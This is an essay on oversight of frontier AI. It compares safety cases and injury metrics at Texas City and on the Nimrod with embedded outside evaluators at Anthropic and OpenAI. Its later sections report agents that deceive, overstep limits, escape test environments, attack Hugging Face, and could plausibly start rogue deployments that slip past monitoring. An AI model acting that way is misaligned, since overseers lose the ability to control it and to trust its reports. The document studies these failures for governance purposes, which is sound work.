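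AI laws mostly penalize developers for failing to meet a duty. California can fine a developer for ignoring the framework it wrote, and the European Commission can fine one for an inadequate summary of training data. In Gujarat, penalties rose with the amount a plant polluted, which gave the dirtiest plants the strongest reason to change, but no AI penalty rises in the same way with the danger a model poses.

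The last condition, a hazard that someone can measure, is the hardest to meet. Factories emit every day, and workplaces in dangerous industries have injuries every year, but catastrophic AI failures are rare. Suppose researchers compare two equally large groups of AI developers, one with a new safety duty and one without. If failures are independent and the duty reduces them by a fraction $d$, the difference becomes statistically significant when the group without the duty has had about

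$$N=\frac{1.96^2\,(2-d)}{d^2}$$

failures. For a reduction of 9.4%, the effect of the California inspections, $N$ is about 830. Even a duty that halved the number of catastrophes would need about 23 of them in the unprotected group before anyone could be reasonably sure that it worked. Nobody should want that study to be possible.

Evidence from other industries comes from favourable conditions, because economists can study only hazards they can count. Coglianese and Lazer argue in *Management-Based Regulation* that planning duties suit cases where companies differ and their results are hard to monitor. Frontier AI fits that description, which is a good reason to require safety frameworks. But when results are hard to monitor, it is also hard to find out whether the frameworks help.

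Nuclear power has a similar problem with rare disasters. King and Lenox cite research crediting the industry's own safety institute with reducing the risk of accidents. Unlike Responsible Care, the institute oversaw only a few companies, which regulation had partly shielded from competition. It could also give its findings to the government's nuclear regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. Frontier AI also has few companies, but they compete fiercely, and regulators are only beginning to use their powers over them.

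Regulators can count smaller failures instead. Agents bypass restrictions, attackers get past safeguards and models leave test environments often enough to compare rates before and after a new rule. California's complaint alleges more than 80 losses of control at OpenAI alone. As the California researchers did with injuries, regulators would need to use a source of data that does not change merely because companies start keeping better records. They would also need to count failures that share causes with rare disasters, since a company can become much better at preventing frequent, minor failures without removing those causes.

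## Safety records before the Texas City and Nimrod accidents

By 2004, BP's oil refinery in Texas City, near Houston, had a low injury rate and a growing number of leaks. On 23 March 2005 an explosion there killed 15 people. In September 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. A year earlier, its manufacturer and the Ministry of Defence (MOD) had finished a long written argument that Nimrods were safe. Inquiries into the two accidents recorded in detail what people had measured, signed and known beforehand.

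### Injuries and explosions

The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board's final report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), describes how operators restarting a 170-foot tower pumped in flammable liquid for over three hours without letting any out. The level gauge covered only a five-foot span near the bottom, and it showed the level falling while the tower overfilled. Liquid then escaped through the relief valves and out of an old stack with no flare to burn it off. An idling pickup truck probably ignited the vapour. All the dead were contractors working in or near trailers that BP had placed as little as 121 feet from the base of the stack.

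BP set up an outside panel, chaired by former Secretary of State James Baker, to examine its safety management. The panel, usually called the Baker Panel (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007), distinguished personal safety from process safety. Personal safety covers falls, cuts and vehicle accidents, which usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety covers leaks, fires and explosions, which are rare but can kill many people at once. Preventing them depends on work such as inspecting pipes and testing alarms.

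The usual measure of personal safety is the number of recordable injuries per 100 full-time workers in a year. A large site has enough injuries for managers to see a trend, but it may go decades without a disaster. Suppose a refinery's yearly chance of a disaster doubles from 1 in 50 to 1 in 25. Its chance of avoiding one for the next five years falls only from 90% to 82%, so five years without a disaster is weak evidence that the risk is still at the lower level. BP's injury rate also counted a death as one injury, so a fatal burn raised the rate no more than a badly cut hand did.

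The CSB's figures show how differently the refinery's measures moved before the explosion.

| Measure | Change before the explosion | Part of the site's bonus scheme in 2003–2004? |
|---|---|---|
| Recordable injury rate | "Best ever", according to managers in July 2004 | Yes, as the only safety measure |
| Process safety tasks completed | Fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004 | No |
| Leaks and other losses of containment | Rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004 | No |

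At BP's Texas City refinery, safety counted for 10% of the bonus and cost for 50%. The refinery's process safety manager said that completion of process safety tasks had fallen since 2003, when BP removed this measure from the bonus formula. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts such a decline when an employer stops rewarding one of two competing tasks, but the link to the bonus is one manager's explanation, and the refinery was also short of money.

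### What BP's managers had been told

Managers had plenty of warning, much of it in documents they had commissioned:

- In 2002, a study found over 80 releases of flammable material in two years and "serious concerns about the potential for a major site incident". It also called personal safety excellent.
- In 2003, an internal audit called the condition of the refinery's equipment and infrastructure poor.
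- In January 2005, consultants who had surveyed 1,080 employees reported "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". Workers thought managers worried too much about seat belts.
- On 15 March 2005, the site's own safety plan warned that the refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months".

Two days after that last warning, the head of the refinery told supervisors that safety performance so far that year "may be the best ever". The explosion came six days later. A BP vice president told the CSB that executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but had not done so because injury rates had improved.

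The audits and surveys found the hazard, so the complaint that paperwork crowds out safety does not fully fit this case. BP's mistake was to give more weight to the injury rate than to those documents. Better indicators might not have been enough, since the CSB blamed cost-cutting, including a 41% fall in maintenance spending during the 1990s. But the Baker Panel said it did not have enough information to conclude whether BP had ever intentionally withheld safety money for budgetary reasons.

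Other paperwork at the refinery was nearly worthless. Staff marked the analysis of where to put the trailers as complete without seriously assessing the hazard. They ticked off steps in the start-up procedure that nobody had completed, and marked an outdated version of the procedure as current. Nobody carried out the review before start-up to clear non-essential people from the area, which could have saved lives.

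The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, also relied heavily on injury rates to decide where to inspect. According to the Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*, OSHA had made only one planned process safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998. This supports the claim that governments choose what is easy to check, although OSHA also had too few inspectors trained for harder work. Inspectors could recognize this kind of hazard when they looked for it. In 1992 OSHA cited a similar drum and stack at the refinery as unsafe, then withdrew the citation in a settlement with Amoco, then the owner.

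### The Nimrod safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The Nimrod's safety case should have been a good opportunity to find old design faults. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an inquiry for the British government by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that competent work on the safety case would have prevented the accident.

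The likely mechanism was simple. Fuel leaked onto a duct that carried hot air from the engines, in a part of the aircraft that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. The review's summary, which Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints, explains who did the work meant to find such dangers:

1. BAE Systems, the company responsible for the aircraft's design, carried out the first two phases, which identified and assessed the hazards.
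2. An MOD project team accepted BAE's work and completed the third phase, in which it dealt with the remaining hazards.
3. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser.

At the handover in 2004, BAE had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". According to a summary reprinted by Parallel Project Training, BAE did not tell its customer how much work was unfinished. The MOD team signed off the work with QinetiQ's support, and later classed the fire hazard from the hot duct as tolerable. After the crash, BAE said that the cause "will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*.

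Each organisation could point to another's involvement. BAE had a customer to check its work, the MOD had hired experts, and QinetiQ was advising on a document BAE had written. An official counting signatures would have found an author, a customer and an independent adviser. In Gujarat, auditors became more accurate when engineers repeated the auditors' measurements, but nobody did the equivalent for the Nimrod.

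Haddon-Cave thought the exercise was ruined from the start by a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for decades (quoted in Pennington, *Normalisation of Deviance*). People who believe this will treat missing evidence as a gap in the file, when it might point to a fault in the aircraft. According to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, the review compared the work to archaeology because the safety case's writers dug up old design documents to show that the aircraft was safe instead of analysing it afresh.

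The flying record was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because the aircraft and its work had changed. Engineers had added air-to-air refuelling equipment, which the review identified as a source of fire risk. In a 2013 speech, *Piper 25 Oil & Gas UK Conference* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary), Haddon-Cave added that the ageing fleet had flown more intensively from the late 1990s, and that fuel leaks in earlier decades had come to seem normal. A developer who argues that its next AI model is safe because earlier ones caused no disaster would make a similar mistake if the new model is more capable or has access to more tools.

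Money and reorganisation also mattered in the Nimrod accident, as they had at Texas City. *The Nimrod Review* describes pressure on the MOD's logistics organisation to cut costs by 20% in five years, and a 1998 report that warned of low staffing and declining experience in the Nimrod fleet. The safety case missed the danger from the leak and the hot duct but did not create either of them.

### Demonstrating safety and creating it

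Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, give a useful name to what went wrong in both cases. "Safety work" is anything an organisation does mainly to manage safety, such as writing plans and holding meetings. "The safety of work" means that people do not get hurt. Rae and Provan argue that safety work is primarily a performance, which may make people safer but also has other purposes. Their model, as the critical blog post *Smoke Screen Safety* summarises it, divides safety work into four kinds:

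| Kind of safety work | Purpose | Example from Texas City |
|---|---|---|
| Social | Affirm that safety matters | A presentation with photographs of workers who had died |
| Demonstrated | Prove safety to outsiders | Records for an inspector |
| Administrative | Set and follow rules | The form for siting the trailers |
| Physical | Change the workplace | Moving the trailers |

Only the action in the last row would have kept the contractors farther from the explosion. But the form, like the kitchen's temperature sheet, could have helped if its author had first worked out what an explosion would do. An MOD guide lists written evidence of meeting legal duties as one reason for a safety case. That purpose is legitimate, but a document can serve it without making an aircraft safer.

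Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019), in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, observed safety professionals and found that they concentrated on the first three kinds. They found physical changes organisationally difficult to make, and they often could not say what a task was meant to achieve. This is suggestive evidence of diversion, but it concerns people with "safety" in their job titles. Other staff may be doing the physical work, such as a maintenance engineer who replaces a corroded pipe.

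### The sites that did not explode

Accident inquiries are biased because they cover only sites where an accident happened. Investigators might find ticked boxes and overdue repairs at most ordinary sites too. Partly for this reason, Rae, Provan and colleagues (2020) argue in *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science* that researchers should study ordinary work instead of accidents.

The objection limits what the two cases can show. One counterexample is enough to refute the idea that a low injury rate proves a low risk of explosions, but it can't show how often a low injury rate coincides with a high risk of explosions, or that tracking injuries makes explosions more likely. Studies with comparison groups, like those of pollution audits and random inspections, are much better evidence on both questions.

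Texas City can be at least partly compared with BP's four other US refineries. The Baker Panel found complacency about serious risks and tolerance of unsafe practices at all five, and said that BP was not alone in using injury rates to judge process safety. Those weaknesses cannot fully explain why the disaster happened at Texas City. But the refinery stood out on measures closer to the hazard. In August 2004, its process safety manager reported that it accounted for over 90% of BP's refining losses from process accidents that year and 45% over five years. This is partly because it was BP's largest refinery, but the figures predate the explosion, so they are not a product of hindsight.

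The Nimrod case has no such comparison. Other aircraft may have had equally poor safety cases and never caught fire. Wilkinson's *Review of Leveson Paper* makes this kind of objection to Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer and Baker Panel member who had questioned the evidence for safety cases. Wilkinson says her paper gave too much attention to the Nimrod, and that data from North Sea oil and gas, where operators also write safety cases, do not support her doubts.

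### New indicators and new safety cases

The Baker Panel asked the industry to agree on indicators for process safety. In 2010 the American Petroleum Institute, a trade association, published API 754, which sorts such indicators into four tiers.

| Tier | What it counts | Example from Texas City |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with the most serious consequences | The explosion in March 2005 |
| 2 | Lesser releases | A smaller leak of flammable liquid |
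| 3 | Challenges to safety systems | Start-ups in which the tower's level rose above the gauge's range |
| 4 | Whether people carry out safety tasks | Overdue inspections |

The lower tiers could have given years of warning. In the five years before the explosion, the level in the tower rose above the gauge's range in over three-quarters of start-ups, and operators did not report it. Under API 754, however, companies are expected to publish only the first two tiers, which cover releases, and mostly use the others internally, so outsiders see little of the earlier signs. The losses of control that California alleges at OpenAI resemble the lower-tier indicators more than an injury rate, because they are failures of the barriers meant to contain a model.

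Evidence that the indicators reduced accidents is thin. Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board marks 20th anniversary of Texas City refinery explosion* reports the CSB's view that the industry has made significant advances, including in tracking such indicators. AIHA's *On 20th Anniversary of Fatal Refinery Disaster, CSB Reflects on Lessons Learned* (2025) reports that the board has successfully closed 25 of its 26 recommendations, which shows that somebody acted on them but doesn't establish that explosions became rarer. The CSB's *Investigation Digest* (2025) discusses a fatal 2022 fire at the Toledo refinery, one of the five refineries that the Baker Panel had examined.

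After the Nimrod accident, Haddon-Cave proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases", so that their writers would start with what could go wrong. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* lists his six principles: succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and document-lite. The "home-grown" principle addresses the outsourcing, since people who operate an aircraft know things about it that a contractor's files may not contain. In *Zen and Safety Cases* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), a speech to the nuclear industry, he was still warning against "paper safety" and audits that examine only process.

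Britain's military kept the name "safety case" but changed its guidance. The *MASSC*, a manual from the Military Aviation Authority, has a chapter on common pitfalls that draws on the Nimrod accident. But the evidence a safety case needs may still be missing. A paper from the AAPWG, a military working group on ageing aircraft, says it has proved difficult to show that hazards in particular zones of an aircraft are under control. The Nimrod fire started in such a zone. Many types entered service before engineers routinely analysed hazards by zone, and later modifications may have invalidated older studies.

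Researchers have not tested well whether safety cases make systems safer. Habli (2020), in *Safety Cases*, sets out what a proper evaluation would need: a clear account of what safety cases are for, a theory of how writing one achieves that purpose, and measurements of whether it does. Developers and regulators who adopt safety cases for frontier AI will face the same problem, and they could start collecting this evidence with their first few safety cases. One inexpensive test would be to plant a known flaw in a model or its safeguards and see whether the people writing the safety case find it.

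## Outside evaluators inside AI companies

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had started work inside the company with access close to that of its own staff. A month later, OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. This kind of oversight is the hardest to administer, because evaluators need access to a company's premises and staff. No law required either company to arrange it. These arrangements are therefore the strongest evidence against a one-way drift towards documents.

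Anthropic and OpenAI were both under pressure at the time. In September, after a series of incidents in which agents had left their test environments, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let in outside evaluators who would examine training as well as finished models. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise, and both companies signed the White House accord, which calls for an independent auditor.

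### What the companies agreed to

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to be accountable to the public but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. METR reads the private material and publishes its conclusions. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, an article on a Ukrainian news site, quotes the main terms. Anthropic cannot veto a report, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

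OpenAI gave each organisation a narrower task:

- Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It is looking for signs that models try to subvert the company's controls during training, tests or internal use.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far, including failures that the company's own monitors missed.
- Transluce has six weeks, from early December, to judge whether OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception.
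- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms for Apollo in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Gyges (2026) gives the bluntest account of termination in Anthropic's arrangement, arguing in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that the company could revoke any authority METR had. Gyges wrote this a month before Anthropic announced the details of the arrangement.

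| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have | Selected models, records and staff, depending on the task |
| Payment | None, though Anthropic supplies free use of its models | None for Transluce, though OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Control over publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Transluce and Apollo publish their own reports, but Transluce cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
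| Redaction | Categories set in advance | Transluce: intellectual property and other non-public information. Apollo: confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable |
| Termination | At Anthropic's discretion, according to Gyges | Short pilots with end dates, after which OpenAI must agree to any further access |

Altman had promised "employee-like access". Transluce says its own access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complains that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it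 unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI replied that the field has no standards for such work yet, that the company expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

The limit on Transluce's reporting matters more than the missing Slack messages, because some of the worst hazards arise in the company's unreleased models and Transluce will tell the public nothing about those. But a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings, so people with some power over the company will at least see them.

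### Assessing a company instead of a model

METR had already tried a broader approach in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assesses companies and their internal use of AI. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning, and shared information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved what non-public information it could disclose in the public report. METR designed the exercise to happen periodically, whether or not a company is about to release anything.

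Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this change. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release, which is too late to catch problems in internal use. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, which outsiders can't check by testing the model alone. For example, they can't tell whether the company's monitoring covers every place where it runs a model.

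METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the findings on three questions.

| Question | Finding |
|---|---|
| What could the companies' internal agents do? | Finish some software projects that would take experts days or weeks, with weaker results on strategy and stealth |
| Would agents attempt something harmful? | They routinely deceived or overstepped limits to finish hard tasks, but METR knew of none taking egregious action to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios |
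| Would safeguards stop them? | Monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied |

METR concluded that agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep it going if the company tried hard to shut it down. METR expected sturdier versions to become much more plausible within months. That July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. METR had evidently examined the right hazard, but nobody was obliged to act on its report.

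The work covered more of the causal chain than a system card usually does, because it examined both what the models could do and what the companies had in place to stop them. For example, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing its monitoring. The tests supported two conclusions that a list of Anthropic's safeguards could not have supported. The monitoring had weaknesses, but METR judged that they would be very hard for current models to exploit.

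### What the evaluators have found so far

Some of METR's published findings are unfavourable to Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February assessment of the risks from automated research and said the assessment did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, METR thought a survey about how people used the model was too small and too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk. Five months later Anthropic gave METR more access, so the criticism had not ended METR's role as an evaluator.

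In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had read both the public risk report and a private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version said that AI had sped up Anthropic's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and described it as more likely to be too high than too low, but added that exceeding two overall "seems plausible". Someone who read only the public version could not have known how close to two the company thought the speedup was.

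The same day, METR published the estimate that Mowshowitz later cited against Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. METR held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and headcount. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, so even with deep access, METR did not settle whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold.

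The public has to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", though the evaluators could state their main conclusions about risk freely. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact anything non-public, a much broader right than the categories it announced in October would allow. The work began in August, so it may have followed earlier terms. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. That aim is reasonable if faster AI research is itself the danger, but it also protects the company's commercial lead.

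Cotra (2026), who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish their evidence as well as their verdicts. Without the evidence, other scientists cannot tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one, and a company could safely choose the friendly one. METR's assessment partly met this standard by including a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

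### Independence and the Illinois audits

Gyges doubts that METR is independent enough to check Anthropic. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit. METR is more independent financially. IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that METR accepts no donations from AI companies or their employees. METR's *Updates* lists about $71 million in commitments raised in the six months to August 2026, so it does not need any one company's business. Its funding is closer to the central fund that paid auditors in the Gujarat experiment than to the system that fund replaced.

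Goodfire's position is less clear. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire had declined. Declining is a sign of independence, but an evaluator has a reason to stay on good terms with a company that might one day buy it.

Voluntary access also leaves out companies that do not want evaluators. Illinois has begun to address this with SB 315, signed in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028. California had dropped an audit requirement from its own law. The Illinois requirement is a counterexample to the claim that governments settle for whatever is easiest to check. Developers cannot cancel these audits, but the audits' value will depend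 on how independent the auditors are of the companies and how much the companies must show them.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Both groups can observe daily work from a similar position, but their powers are very different.

| | Resident bank examiners | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
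| Basis of access | Federal law, which makes it a crime to obstruct an examination | Anthropic's consent |
| If the institution refuses a request | The agency can compel it to comply | METR can say so publicly |
| If they find a serious problem | The agency can order repairs, impose fines, remove executives or restrict the business | METR can report it and recommend changes |
| Findings | Mostly confidential | Public, with redactions |

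The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, used these powers against Wells Fargo, whose staff had opened accounts that customers had not asked for. In 2018 it barred Wells Fargo from growing until the bank improved its governance and risk management, and it lifted the limit in 2025. METR could not make Anthropic delay training a larger model. METR has the advantage in the last row of the table because it can warn the public, while a bank's customers seldom learn what its examiners think.

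The number of evaluators also matters. The New York Times reported in 2012 that about 110 examiners from two agencies worked inside JPMorgan Chase. None of them sat in the unit whose trades lost the bank more than $6 billion that year. Six people at Anthropic will have to be very good at deciding where to look. OpenAI has the final say on where assessors can look.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Supervisors can have all these powers and still fail to use them. Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian bank for technology companies, had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and the bank failed the next day. That April, the Federal Reserve published a review of its own supervision of the bank. Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision, led the review.

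The review mainly blamed the bank's managers, but it also strongly criticized the supervisors. In 2021 they had found basic weaknesses in the bank's plans for a cash shortage. They saw problems in several examinations with its exposure to interest rates, but issued no formal finding on them until November 2022. They started preparing an enforcement agreement that year but had not issued it when the bank collapsed. By then the bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks.

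The bank had changed the assumptions in its risk models. This lowered the risk it measured, but it still held the same bonds. Supervisors had access, expertise and legal authority, yet the hazard grew because they did not make the bank fix it in time. METR has less power than the supervisors had. It can find and publish a weakness, but the company decides what to do about it.

### Whether less paperwork means more attention to risk

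In November 2025, under Barr's successor, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve published new instructions for its examiners to put a bank's material financial risks first and avoid "excessive attention to processes, procedures, and documentation" that do not threaten its safety. This policy reflects almost the same complaint that critics make about AI governance. Barr, still a Federal Reserve governor, warned that restraining examiners would make it harder for them to act before dangerous risks built up.

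Supporters and critics of the new policy can both cite Silicon Valley Bank as evidence. Supporters can say that examiners should have spent less time on how the bank ran its committees and more on its bonds. Critics can answer that bad planning was an early warning, since the bank's tests of how it would handle a cash shortage were poor and it then suffered one. The 2023 review also found that supervisors had felt pressure to collect more evidence before acting. If examiners must first show that a problem is financially material, they may again wait too long.

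The dispute turns partly on whether examiners can measure the danger without the paperwork. With bonds they can. A portfolio's duration, $D$, expresses how sensitive its value is to interest rates, and a rise of $\Delta r$ reduces that value by a fraction of roughly

$$D\,\Delta r$$

A bond portfolio with a duration of six years loses about 12% of its value if interest rates rise by two percentage points. To estimate that loss, an examiner needs a list of the bonds, not the minutes of the risk committee.

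Nobody has a formula like that for the chance that an agent will escape from a test. AI evaluators have to infer much of the risk from how a company trains, restricts and monitors its models, so telling them to disregard process would remove much of their evidence. They could still skip documents that don't help anyone find a hazard. The engineers at the industrial software startup made a similar distinction between logs and technical documentation.

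### How embedded evaluation could become an artifact

Anyone can check that a company has evaluators in its offices, and the company can benefit from advertising their presence. When Anthropic announced METR's access, it was planning to sell shares to the public at an expected valuation above $2 trillion. IT之家 reports that the company devoted much of its presentation to investors that week to its safety measures. The presence of six evaluators might reassure investors who don't ask what the evaluators were able to see, much as an official could have counted the signatures on the Nimrod safety case without checking its analysis.

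Repeated refusals of access would be one sign that this had happened. Another would be redactions that grew until readers had only the evaluators' conclusions. METR's November assessment is already fairly close to that, but one report isn't enough to show a trend. Delays in publication could have a similar effect. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This makes sense for a weakness that an attacker could exploit, but after a long enough delay the report would come too late to warn anyone.

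The most telling evidence would be whether evaluators' findings change companies' decisions. Four days after METR called it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the early warning threshold, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and judged that the new model had not crossed the company's threshold for automated research. METR had not said that the July models definitely crossed the early warning threshold, so this doesn't show that Anthropic ignored METR. But if evaluators kept publishing doubts and no company ever delayed a training run, strengthened a safeguard or corrected a public claim as a result, the evaluators' presence would be decoupled from the decisions it was supposed to influence.

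Incidents are a harder test of embedded evaluators, who should find some failures before the victims do. By California's account, Hugging Face alerted OpenAI to the July attack. If outsiders keep finding failures first, the evaluators have the wrong access, too few people or the wrong questions. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. METR and Apollo will both look for misbehaviour that arises in training at OpenAI, so readers may be able to compare their findings.

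Some of this evidence should be available soon. Transluce has promised to list what it asked OpenAI for, which requests OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Its pilot is due to end in January 2027.
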